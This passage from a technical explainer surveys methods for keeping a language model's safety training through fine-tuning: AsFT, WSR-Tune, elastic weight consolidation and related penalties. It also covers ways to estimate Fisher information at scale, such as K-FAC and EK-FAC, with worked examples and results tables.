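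Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates were almost exactly perpendicular to d, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But an update that reversed the safety training should point against d and have a clearly negative cosine. A value near zero shows only that the two changes are unrelated in direction. The comparison also does not include benign updates, which may be just as perpendicular.

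Those cosines suggest a simpler explanation for why AsFT works, which is that it keeps the weights close to where they started. The square of the cosine is the share of an update's squared length that lies along d, and for the harmful updates it is about 0.00004%. If d is a single direction, as the cosine comparison assumes, the penalty covers practically the whole update, so it would do almost the same as an ordinary penalty on moving away from the starting weights.

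The researchers showed that penalising only the part of the update along d fails to reduce harm, but that part is so small that penalising it could hardly do anything. A better control would be an ordinary penalty of the same strength on the whole update.

A later test by another group fits this explanation. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with LoRA, AsFT lowered the average attack success rate from 25.9% to 5.3%, but accuracy also fell from 36.2% to 19.7%. They used the same λ but a learning rate six times higher than in the original paper, so better hyperparameter tuning might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

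### Freezing after a change of coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that freezing fails because individual weights are the wrong units to freeze. Suppose that two weights, w₁ and w₂, multiply inputs that are always equal when the model reads a harmful request. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ then affects the refusal. Freezing only w₁ doesn't protect the sum, since training can still change w₂, and freezing both leaves nothing to train. The alternative is to describe the pair by its sum and difference, freeze the sum, and train only the difference. The refusal then stays the same, and the model can still learn from prompts on which the two inputs differ.

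Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for whole weight matrices in four steps:

1. Run the model on harmful requests with refusals and record the inputs to each weight matrix W.
2. Find the main directions in which those inputs vary and arrange them as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Rewrite W as W̃ = WU, so that each number in W̃, called a coefficient, controls the response to one of those directions.
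4. Freeze the 10% of coefficients with the largest gradients on the safety examples, and fine-tune the rest.

Multiplying W̃ by the transpose of U converts it back to ordinary weights. Freezing a coefficient fixes a weighted sum of many ordinary weights rather than any single weight. At the 10% setting, 98.2% of the ordinary weights could still change, but only in combinations that kept the frozen sums constant.

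The researchers first gave each model extra safety training, then compared WSR-Tune with ordinary full fine-tuning on mathematics. The attack success rate is an average over plain requests and three methods of disguising them.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
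| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Safety improved on all six models, and accuracy fell on only one. The gains were large for the two Llama-2 models and small for the others, which had lost less safety during ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, no plain harmful request succeeded even after ordinary fine-tuning, so all of the improvement came from disguised requests. That protection is useful, but the result doesn't show whether the method can preserve refusals of plain harmful requests when fine-tuning would otherwise remove them.

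The new coordinates also did not completely separate safety from other skills. The researchers measured how much of the model's internal activity on new examples was covered by the mask of frozen coefficients. In the original coordinates, the mask covered 32% of the activity on safety examples and 29% on mathematics. In the new coordinates, it covered 53% and 36%. The mask was more selective, but it still restricted a good deal of what the model uses for mathematics.

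### Do coordinates explain the conflicting results?

Kim, Won and colleagues compared freezing in the old and new coordinates on two models, and the new coordinates reduced attack success much more on one than on the other. On a version of Llama-2-7B that lost much of its safety, freezing 10% of the original weights reduced the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 34.0%. Freezing 10% of the new coefficients reduced it to 14.7%, while freezing half the original weights reduced it only to 18.4%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 9.2% when important weights were frozen in the original coordinates and 6.9% in the new ones. Accuracy was slightly higher in the original coordinates, at 40.4% compared with 39.0%.

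The gap on the chat model may be mostly noise. In another test, the researchers reordered the rows of the rewritten matrices and flipped some of their signs. Mathematically, this should not affect which coefficients the method freezes or how it trains the others. Yet the attack success rate was 8.4% instead of 6.9%, so rounding and other incidental differences between training runs can apparently shift the result by about 1.5 percentage points.

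Freezing only 1% of the new coefficients also worked as well as freezing 10%, with an attack success rate of 6.8%. This could mean that safety is highly concentrated in the new coordinates, but the change of coordinates could also explain some of the result. The optimiser scales its steps separately for each coordinate, so changing the coordinates changes how the model trains even if nothing is frozen. The main comparison doesn't include a run in the new coordinates without freezing, so it can't separate the effect of freezing from the effect of changing coordinates.

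Coordinates also cannot explain why different groups get different results from freezing original weights. Wei and colleagues found that freezing about 10% of them did not help when fine-tuning used 50 or more examples, but in the newer experiments it more than halved the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues note the same conflict in earlier work, where two other groups reported that freezing safety regions did preserve safety. When Kim, Won and colleagues tried one of those methods, which freezes neurons, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended with an attack success rate of 54.4%, compared with 9.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing at most 1% of the weights should not make a model so much less safe, so something else about that run probably differed, such as the safety training beforehand.

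The disagreement more likely comes from the fine-tuning data. Wei and colleagues trained on Alpaca, in which the assistant complies with every request, while the newer experiments mostly used mathematics problems, which put less direct pressure on refusals. The two groups also used different methods to choose what to freeze. WSR-Tune ranks coefficients by their gradients alone, which avoids ignoring a small weight that has a large influence.

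Small parts of a model can be necessary for its refusals, but nobody has shown that they contain everything fine-tuning must leave unchanged to preserve safety. Better coordinates probably help, and they matter for Fisher-based methods too, because a diagonal Fisher estimate also treats weights one at a time. A fair test of how much they help would repeat the Alpaca experiment in both coordinate systems, using the same score, freezing the same share and doing several training runs in each.

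## How does elastic weight consolidation turn Fisher information into protection?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to a model's weights during fine-tuning, and the same change incurs a larger penalty in a weight with a higher Fisher value. Any weight can still change, whereas freezing fixes some weights completely and leaves the rest unconstrained. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compared the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to the old task.

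### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats the weights as unknown quantities, so each setting of them has some probability given the training data. The distribution of these probabilities after training is called the posterior. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior from the old task can serve as the starting point, or prior, for the new one:

log P(θ | old data, new data) = log P(new data | θ) + log P(θ | old data) + constant

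The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss. The second contains everything the old data imply about the weights. If we could store the second term exactly, we would not need the old examples, because maximising the sum would give the same result as training on both tasks together.

Nobody can store it for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian, the familiar bell-shaped distribution. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps:

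1. Training on the old task ends at weights θ*, where the posterior has a peak. The gradient is zero there, so close to θ* the log-posterior is a constant minus ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where H is the curvature of the old loss. This describes a Gaussian centred on θ*. H is its precision, the inverse of its variance, and is high where the old data leave little doubt about a weight's value.
2. If the model predicts the old data almost perfectly, H is roughly N × F, where N is the number of old examples.
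3. F is too large to store, so EWC keeps only its diagonal, one value Fᵢ per weight.
4. An adjustable number λ replaces N.

Reversing the signs turns the log-probability into a loss to minimise:

loss = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Apart from λ and the missing off-diagonal entries, the penalty is the first section's estimate of KL divergence, ½ΔᵀFΔ. This gives a second justification for the penalty, which may be the better one for safety. The Bayesian argument assumes that θ* is a minimum of the old loss, but a developer rarely stops safety training at an exact minimum of the safety loss. The KL estimate holds at any starting weights because its first-order term always vanishes. However, it only justifies keeping the model's refusals as they were before fine-tuning, including any mistakes in them.

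### Where the weights settle

Fine-tuning stops making progress when the gradient of the whole loss is zero. For each weight, this means

θᵢ − θᵢ* = −(∂L_task/∂θᵢ) / (λFᵢ)

A weight's displacement is the negative gradient of the new task's loss with respect to that weight, evaluated at the final weights, divided by λFᵢ. A weight with Fᵢ = 0 moves until this gradient is zero.

In a simple example, a model has two weights that both start at 0. The new task's loss, ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², is lowest when both weights are 1. Safety depends much more on the first weight, with F = (9, 1), so the safety penalty for a move is ½(9θ₁² + θ₂²). With λ = 1, the first weight settles where θ₁ − 1 + 9θ₁ = 0, which is 0.1. The second settles at 0.5.

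| Training | θ₁ | θ₂ | Task loss | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The uniform penalty in the table treats both weights alike. Its strength (about 2.7) was chosen to give the same task loss as EWC, but it reduces safety more than twice as much. EWC's advantage comes entirely from the difference between the two Fisher values, and with F = (5, 5) it would be a uniform penalty. The example also makes EWC look better than it would in practice, because F describes the reduction in safety exactly, which no estimate for a real model does.

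The second weight matters less, but it accounts for 0.125 of the remaining 0.17 in damage to safety because it moved five times as far as the first. A large model has many weights with small Fisher values, and their contributions can add up. These weights also move furthest from θ*, where the quadratic approximation is least reliable.

The penalty sets no hard limit on how far a weight can move. If the new task pulls steadily on a weight, a pull ten times as strong moves it ten times as far and does a hundred times as much damage by this measure. Benign data may pull only weakly on the weights behind refusals, but poisoned data pull on them directly, so a value of λ that was adequate for benign data may be far too small for poisoned data.

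### The first tests

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. Each new task used the same images with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. A uniform penalty greatly reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and remained accurate on the first, as in the two-weight example.

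The researchers also trained agents on ten Atari video games in random order, returning to the same games several times. The maximum total score was 10, with one point for each game played at human level or better. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. The agents also had a separate short-term memory for each game and a few weights reserved for it, so EWC wasn't the only protection.

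EWC can protect one task with little harm to another if they use different weights. If they use the same weights, λ determines which task loses performance. In the digit experiments, two tasks that differed only in a small patch of pixels had Fisher matrices that overlapped throughout the network. When almost the whole image was rearranged, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. Fine-tuning a chat model probably involves a good deal of sharing, since refusals and ordinary answers both depend on the weights that produce fluent text.

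### Several tasks, one penalty

A company may fine-tune the same model several times. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed that EWC keep the weights close to those learned for both earlier tasks, with either two penalties or one combined penalty. Huszár showed that two penalties with separate anchors count the first task's data twice.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight and three tasks have the losses ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)², each with a curvature of 1. Training on all three together would put the weight at 1. In sequence, the first task puts it at 0, and the second, with a penalty anchored at 0, moves it to 0.5. If the third task then has one penalty anchored at 0 and another at 0.5, the weight ends at 0.83. This is too close to the first task's optimum because the anchor at 0.5 already accounts for the first task, so adding the penalty at 0 counts that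 task twice.

Huszár corrects this by adding the Fisher values together and using only the latest weights as the anchor. In the example, the penalty becomes (2/2)(θ − 0.5)², and the weight ends at exactly 1. For any number of tasks, the developer stores only one copy of the weights and one running total of Fisher values. van de Ven also uses this version. Huszár notes that researchers can miss the bias in the two-penalty version if they tune λ separately for each task, since a larger λ for later tasks partly cancels it.

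The correction assumes that the developer wants to protect every earlier task. A developer who wants to preserve safety training, but not what the model learned from previous customers, should leave the anchor at the safety-trained weights. If the developer moved the anchor after each customer's job and kept only the safety Fisher values, each new job would start with a penalty of zero despite the earlier drift, so small losses of safety could accumulate.

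### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

Two other methods use the same quadratic penalty with a different measure of importance in place of Fᵢ. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measure importance while the network is still learning the old task. At each training step, they multiply a weight's gradient by the change in that weight, which approximates its share of the fall in the loss. Adding these shares over the whole of training gives ωᵢ, and then

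importance of weight i = ωᵢ / (Dᵢ² + ξ)

Dᵢ is the distance between the weight's initial and final values, and ξ is a small constant that keeps the result finite when a weight hardly moves. Dividing by the squared distance converts a drop in loss into a curvature. If the loss is quadratic and the weights act independently, a weight with curvature h that travels a distance D to its minimum reduces the loss by ½hD², so its importance is ½h. Zenke and colleagues leave the factor ½ out of their penalty, so it has the same form as EWC's, with h in place of Fᵢ.

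Synaptic Intelligence needs a record of the training, so a developer who has only the finished safety-trained model can't use it. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that it can also underestimate the importance of weights that were already useful before the old task began, because training may not change them much. The constant ξ can make the underestimate severe. With h = 10, D = 0.01 and ξ = 0.1, the importance is 0.005, whereas without ξ it would be 5. Safety training starts from a pretrained model, so the method could underestimate many of the weights that safety training relies on.

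Aljundi and colleagues' own method, Memory Aware Synapses, works on a finished model. It measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output:

importance of weight i = average over inputs x of | ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ |

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the network produces, and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. The calculation needs inputs but no correct answers, so for a safety-trained model it needs harmful requests but not refusals to go with them. The Fisher matrix does not need correct answers either, unless the developer uses the empirical version.

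For a single prompt with the refusal logit z from the first section, a weight's importance under Memory Aware Synapses is 2|z| × |∂z/∂θᵢ|, and the square root of its Fisher value is √(p(1 − p)) × |∂z/∂θᵢ|. Both are proportional to |∂z/∂θᵢ|, so they rank the weights in the same order. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that both Memory Aware Synapses and Synaptic Intelligence approximate the square root of Fisher information. For Synaptic Intelligence, the paper attributes both this relationship and the method's performance to a previously unnoticed bias.

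Taking the square root of each Fisher value keeps the weights in the same order of importance but narrows the gaps between them. In the two-weight example, the importances become 3 and 1 instead of 9 and 1. When the penalty's overall strength is adjusted to give the same task loss of 0.53, the weights settle at 0.17 and 0.39, and the safety loss is 0.21. That is slightly worse than EWC's 0.17 but much better than the uniform penalty's 0.37.

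The measures differ more when a developer averages over many prompts. At p = 0.5, the logit is zero, so a prompt adds nothing to the importances in Memory Aware Synapses, even though its Fisher information is at its maximum. At p = 0.99, the prompt counts heavily in Memory Aware Synapses and very little in F. A prompt at p = 0.01, where the model almost always complies, counts just as heavily in Memory Aware Synapses. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) criticises EWC for giving too little protection to confident predictions, and Memory Aware Synapses for protecting weights that produce large negative logits, which barely affect the output probabilities.

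### The difficulty with LoRA

In LoRA, the effect of an entry in the factor B depends on the entries of the other factor, A, that multiply it, and these change during training. This is a problem for the obvious way to add EWC, which is to compute a Fisher value for every entry of B and A and penalise each factor separately.

Suppose a single weight, w = w₀ + ba, has Fisher value F. LoRA starts with b = 0, and in this example a starts at 0.5. By the chain rule, the Fisher value of b is a²F = 0.25F, and that of a is b²F = 0. If fine-tuning then moves b to 1 and a to 4, the weight moves by 4, so the correct penalty (with λ = 1) is ½ × F × 4² = 8F. Penalizing a and b separately gives a total of only 0.125F, because the change in a adds no penalty and the penalty on b still uses the starting value of a.

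Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, prove that separate penalties generally omit the interaction between the factors. Their method, EWC-LoRA, trains only the factors but applies the penalty to their product:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢⱼ (BA)ᵢⱼ²

After each task, they compute the squared gradients for the full weight matrix and add them to a running total. They then merge BA into the weights, discard the task's data and start the next task with new factors. The running total follows Huszár's single-penalty scheme, except that they multiply the old total by 0.9 at each update. By the tenth task, the first task's Fisher values have shrunk to 43% of their original size. This fading is reasonable when all tasks matter equally and old estimates go out of date, but a developer is unlikely to want the protection of safety training to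 fade.

They compared the alternatives on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, by training an image model on ten tasks in sequence, each with ten classes. In the table, "retained" shows how much of its best accuracy on each earlier task the model kept, and "learned" compares its accuracy on each new task with that of a model trained on that task alone.

| Penalty | Final accuracy | Retained | Learned |
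|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 87.6% | 98.9% |
| On BA, Fisher computed in advance | 83.9% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| On B and A separately | 86.4% | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| On BA, Fisher updated after each task | 87.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

EWC-LoRA did best, beating separate penalties by 1.5 points, and with five runs per method that difference is probably not due to chance. But separate penalties achieved about 70% of the improvement, so ignoring the interaction does less harm in practice than the single-weight example might suggest.

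The poor result for Fisher values computed in advance may not apply to safety training, even though the developer would also compute them before any customer's data arrive. Zheng and colleagues attribute the result partly to noise from the frozen weights, but this is hard to reconcile with their own proof that the gradients for W and for BA are identical. The timing seems more important. They computed the values on a model that had not yet learned any of the ten tasks, so the values could not reflect which weights the tasks would depend on. A safety-trained model already refuses harmful requests when the developer computes F, so the values could reflect which weights refusal depends on.

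EWC-LoRA raised final accuracy over plain LoRA by an average of about nine percentage points across four image datasets. More than half of the total gain came from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image models often misclassify, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 59.9%. On three of the datasets, EWC-LoRA was the best of the continual-learning methods tested. On the fourth, ImageNet-R, it reached 72.9%, compared with 78.7% for a method that gives each task its own components.

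The evidence from language models is more limited. EWC-LoRA averaged 63.1% with a one-billion-weight Llama model on four text-classification tasks learned in three orders, while the better of two rival methods averaged 60.3%. The comparison did not include plain LoRA, so it does not show how much the Fisher penalty contributed.

The method loses some of LoRA's memory savings because it stores one Fisher value for every weight in the matrices it adapts. In the image experiments, memory use rose from about 18 to 24 gigabytes, while training time hardly changed.

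### Choosing λ

In the Bayesian derivation, the task loss is a sum over the new examples, and λ is the number of old examples. Most software averages the task loss instead. To match, the whole objective is divided by the number of new examples, so λ becomes the ratio of old examples to new ones.

The values that work are far from this. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, where the tasks were equally large, the best λ was 10⁵ with a more exact calculation of F and 10⁷ with the empirical Fisher. One likely reason is that well-trained models make confident predictions, which lead to tiny Fisher values, as in the refusal example. Van de Ven also found that the best λ could differ by orders of magnitude depending on how the software computed F, and advises against copying it from another paper. In practice, λ has to be found by trial, which for safety means fine-tuning with several values and testing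 each resulting model on harmful requests.

*Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows what a developer gives up as λ rises. It proposes a rival method, GAIN, which rescales existing weights instead of adding a LoRA product, and uses EWC as a baseline. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, on eight kinds of text in sequence, including medical abstracts, financial text and books. After training on each kind, they estimated Fisher values for the LoRA factors from 64 passages. They compared the trained model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, with the original model's.

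| Training | Perplexity on each domain just after learning it | Perplexity on earlier domains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without EWC | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| λ = 10³ | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| λ = 10⁴ | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| λ = 10⁵ | −14.7% | −11.7% |

Without EWC, the model ended up worse at predicting the earlier domains than it was before training on any of them. At λ = 10⁵, it kept most of what it had learned about them, but it had learned much less in the first place.

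Increasing λ from zero to 10³ improved the result on earlier domains by 8.4 percentage points and reduced new learning by only 0.2. Increasing it from 10⁴ to 10⁵ improved the result on earlier domains by 6.4 points but reduced new learning by 6.8. Yao and colleagues penalised the two LoRA factors separately, so a penalty on their product might have given a better trade-off. Replay with 16 stored passages from each earlier domain did better than the strongest EWC setting on both measures, with perplexity 22.4% lower on new domains and 13.7% lower on earlier ones.

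This test covered text domains, not safety. Perplexity averages over every token in a passage, but a refusal can depend on the first few tokens of an answer. Those tokens could change even if the penalty keeps average prediction almost unchanged. A λ that works well for medical text may also be too weak for refusals, or stronger than necessary.

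## How is Fisher information estimated for a model with billions of weights?

The full Fisher matrix of a large language model is too large to store, so researchers estimate a simplified version from a sample of prompts and answers. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and would fill roughly 200 million one-terabyte drives at four bytes per entry. Storing only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight, takes 28 GB, twice the size of the model itself in the usual 16-bit format.

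### Four ways to average over answers

The Fisher matrix is an average of squared scores over the answers a model might give. Van de Ven compares four ways to compute this average for image classifiers, whose answers are labels.

The exact method computes a gradient for every possible label, squares it and weights it by the model's probability for that label. The sampling method draws one label from those probabilities, so it needs only one gradient per example and still gives the right value on average. The empirical Fisher also needs one gradient per example, but uses the label in the dataset. A fourth method averages the gradients of a whole batch of examples, usually for the dataset's labels, and squares the result.

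For the model that refuses with 99% probability, the exact Fisher information for the refusal logit is 0.0099. A sampled refusal gives a squared score of 0.0001 and a sampled compliance gives 0.98, so most samples are far too low, but the rare compliances make the estimate correct on average. If every answer in the dataset is a refusal, the empirical Fisher is always 0.0001.

The batch method computes a different quantity. Suppose two examples have gradients of +3 and −3 for the same weight. The average of the squares is 9, but the square of the average is 0. More generally, if a weight's gradients have mean m and variance v, then on average

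squaring each gradient first gives v + m²

squaring the mean of b gradients gives v/b + m²

Averaging gradients over a batch of 128 examples removes most of the variance. The estimate then depends largely on whether the examples' gradients for the weight have the same sign, which the Fisher matrix does not measure. If the software sampled the labels from the model, m would be zero and multiplying by b would correct the estimate, but no such correction works in general with the dataset's labels.

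Van de Ven suggests that the batch method spread because PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, normally provides only the combined gradient of a batch. Two popular continual-learning libraries use the batch method, which probably makes it the most common version in published EWC results. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer library that overcomes PyTorch's limitation by recording each layer's inputs and output gradients during ordinary batched training and recovering every example's gradient from them.

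### How much the choice matters

Van de Ven trained small networks with EWC on five tasks in sequence and repeated every run 30 times. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart. On handwritten digits, all four methods reached about 99.1% accuracy, compared with 85.4% without EWC. The methods differed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The table shows the result at each method's best λ, with standard errors, and the time EWC added to a training run of 627 seconds.

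| Method | Final accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% ± 0.7 | 345 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% ± 0.7 | 41 s |
| Sampled labels | 83.8% ± 0.7 | 190 s |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.3% ± 0.8 | 190 s |
| Squared batch gradients | 83.4% ± 0.7 | 40 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% ± 1.3 | – |

Van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The gap between the exact and empirical versions is 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the runs are independent. Even the empirical Fisher achieved nearly 90% of the exact version's improvement over no EWC. Van de Ven's advice to save time by using fewer examples instead of a cruder formula is better supported. Cutting the exact method to 500 examples removed most of the added time, and the result was only 0.3 points worse.

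That advice is harder to follow for text. Each of these tasks had only two labels, so the exact method needed just two gradients per example.

### Whole answers and next tokens

A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, can produce about 10²²⁵ different 50-token answers, which is too many for any computer to sum over.

The structure of the model offers a partial way out. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Given the tokens before it, each token's score averages to zero, so the products of scores at different positions also average to zero and drop out. This leaves

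F = average over the model's own answers of { F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ }

where Fₜ is the Fisher matrix for the choice of token at position t, given everything before it. Summing over the vocabulary gives each Fₜ exactly, so only the text leading up to each position still needs sampling. The price is one gradient per vocabulary token per position, or 1.6 million gradients for a single 50-token answer.

Sampling the next token takes far less computation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) feed existing text to the model and draw one token from its predictions at every position. A single gradient calculation then covers the whole passage. The drawn tokens serve only as labels, and the model still reads the original text.

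This yields the Fisher matrix for next-token predictions along that text, not for answers the model would write itself. If the text consists of stored refusals and the model almost always refuses, the two matrices should be close, because most of the model's own answers would also be refusals. But the estimate would not cover how the model continues once it has begun to comply.

### Kronecker factors

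The simplest way to shrink the matrix is to keep only its diagonal, which requires computing one squared gradient per example. This discards all interactions between weights, so in the earlier example, where the refusal logit is the sum of two weights, the diagonal wrongly penalises changes that offset each other.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps many of these links. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, trace its uses from faster training to merging models. It relies on the way a weight matrix works. The matrix multiplies a list of inputs, a, to produce a list of outputs. If g is the gradient with respect to those outputs, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher entry for two weights is therefore an average of four numbers multiplied together, and K-FAC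 splits it in two:

average of (gᵢ gₖ aⱼ aₗ) ≈ average of (gᵢ gₖ) × average of (aⱼ aₗ)

For a weight matrix with M inputs and P outputs, the approximation requires only an M × M table for the inputs, K_in, and a P × P table for the output gradients, K_out. It assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently, and it sets Fisher information entries between weights in different matrices to zero.

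K-FAC handles the two-weight example correctly if both weights are in the same matrix and always receive equal inputs. All four entries of K_in are then equal, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount adds no penalty. If the weights are in different matrices, K-FAC is wrong in the same way as the diagonal approximation.

The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, finds the main directions in which the inputs and output gradients vary, rewrites the weight matrix using those directions as coordinates, and measures the mean squared gradient for each new coordinate. This gives a diagonal estimate in better coordinates. WSR-Tune, the freezing method described earlier, changed coordinates in a similar way, but only on the input side. EK-FAC still ignores links between the new coordinates. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*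 (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) found that modelling some of these links gave a better compressed summary of a model's gradients.

For a weight matrix with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores M² + P² + MP numbers. That is three times the number of weights in a square matrix and about four times the number in a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs. For a model with the layer sizes of Llama-2-7B, EK-FAC takes about 96 GB at four bytes per number, compared with 28 GB for the Fisher diagonal.

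Most work on these estimates in language models serves training-data attribution, which tries to work out how much each training example contributed to an answer. Attribution needs the inverse of the Fisher matrix, and with K-FAC the cost of inversion grows as M³ + P³ for each weight matrix. A penalty on fine-tuning needs no inverse. For a change ΔW in one weight matrix, K-FAC gives

ΔᵀFΔ ≈ trace(K_out ΔW K_in ΔWᵀ)

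which takes a few matrix multiplications at each training step.

Methods built for attribution also leave gaps that would matter more in a penalty. Grosse and colleagues estimate the matrix only for the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. They treat the attention weights, which combine information across tokens, as fixed. *Steering by Influence* (2026) does the same. A safety penalty built this way would let the attention weights move freely. The missing links between layers may matter too. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) points out that errors from compressing one layer interact with errors in others, and extends the Kronecker approach to estimate cross-layer links in billion-weight models.

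Sampling also makes the estimate somewhat random. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), repeated EK-FAC runs with identical settings sometimes gave different results, probably because the model's sampled answers differed.

### Random projection and LoRA

Random projection shrinks the Fisher matrix by compressing the gradients used to build it. For each weight matrix, the software multiplies the gradient on both sides by fixed random matrices, which reduces it to a small grid of D numbers. The software then forms a D × D Fisher matrix from the compressed gradients. With enough dimensions, random projection roughly preserves lengths and angles, so similar gradients remain similar after compression.

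Storage grows with the square of D, the number of dimensions in a layer's compressed gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 100,000 dimensions per layer. At 147,000, the matrix for a single layer takes more than 80 GB. The paper's method keeps only the r strongest directions among the compressed gradients, which cuts storage from D² to D × r numbers. On GPT-2, a fairly small r came close to the accuracy of the full D × D matrix.

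Projection makes sense for comparing gradients, but it is a doubtful basis for a penalty. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so even a 100,000-dimensional projection keeps only 0.6% of the dimensions. A weight change that the projection maps to zero would not be penalized, however much it altered the model's refusals.

Restricting the estimate to LoRA weights saves even more space. With rank 8, the two factors for the same matrix contain 65,536 numbers, and even their full Fisher matrix would take only 17 GB. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) notes that collecting gradients only for LoRA weights reduces storage per example by orders of magnitude. But the estimate then covers only changes that those factors can make, and it becomes outdated as training changes the factors. The memory saved during training can also be modest. In Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments,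 separate Fisher values for the two factors added 4 GB, compared with 6 GB for values covering the full update.

The table compares storage for one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix at four bytes per number.

| Estimate | Storage | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 1,126 TB | Links with other weight matrices |
| Diagonal | 67 MB | All links between weights |
| K-FAC | 134 MB | Links with other matrices, and dependence between inputs and output gradients |
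| EK-FAC | 201 MB | Links with other matrices and between the new coordinates |
| Projection to 4,096 dimensions | 67 MB | Links with other matrices, and directions outside the projection |
| Diagonal for rank-8 LoRA | 0.3 MB | All links between weights, and changes the factors cannot make |

There is some evidence that compression makes attribution less accurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times on different subsets of a dataset and tested how well several attribution methods predicted the results. EK-FAC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.257 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.184 for TrackStar, which combines random projection with the empirical Fisher. The two methods differ in other ways, so projection may not explain the whole gap. A method that differentiates through the entire training run reached 0.983. These scores measure how well a method predicts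 the effect of removing data, not how well it would work for penalising weight changes.

### The largest models so far

Liu and colleagues ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on Qwen1.5-110B, which has 110 billion weights and is the largest language model on which researchers have reported using either method. They processed 512 passages in about a minute and a half on four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each.

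They did this by first projecting the inputs and output gradients of every weight matrix to 64 dimensions each. That leaves 4,096 coordinates per matrix, even for the model's largest matrices, which have 403 million weights. On the same hardware, two other libraries that kept full-size factors ran out of memory at 7 and 14 billion weights.

The largest model studied without this projection is the 52-billion-weight model that Grosse and colleagues used in 2023. They also had to simplify the calculation for their largest models by dividing the factors into smaller blocks and ignoring links between the blocks. Heo and colleagues have since run EK-FAC on OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights. Li and colleagues studied the 70-billion-weight Apertus model, but used projected gradients instead of Kronecker factors.

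### What 500 examples can measure

Even with unlimited storage, a small sample would leave most of the matrix undetermined. Suppose a developer computes one gradient for each of 500 safety examples, g₁ to g₅₀₀. The estimated cost of a weight change Δ is

ΔᵀFΔ ≈ (1/500) × [ (g₁ᵀΔ)² + (g₂ᵀΔ)² + … + (g₅₀₀ᵀΔ)² ]

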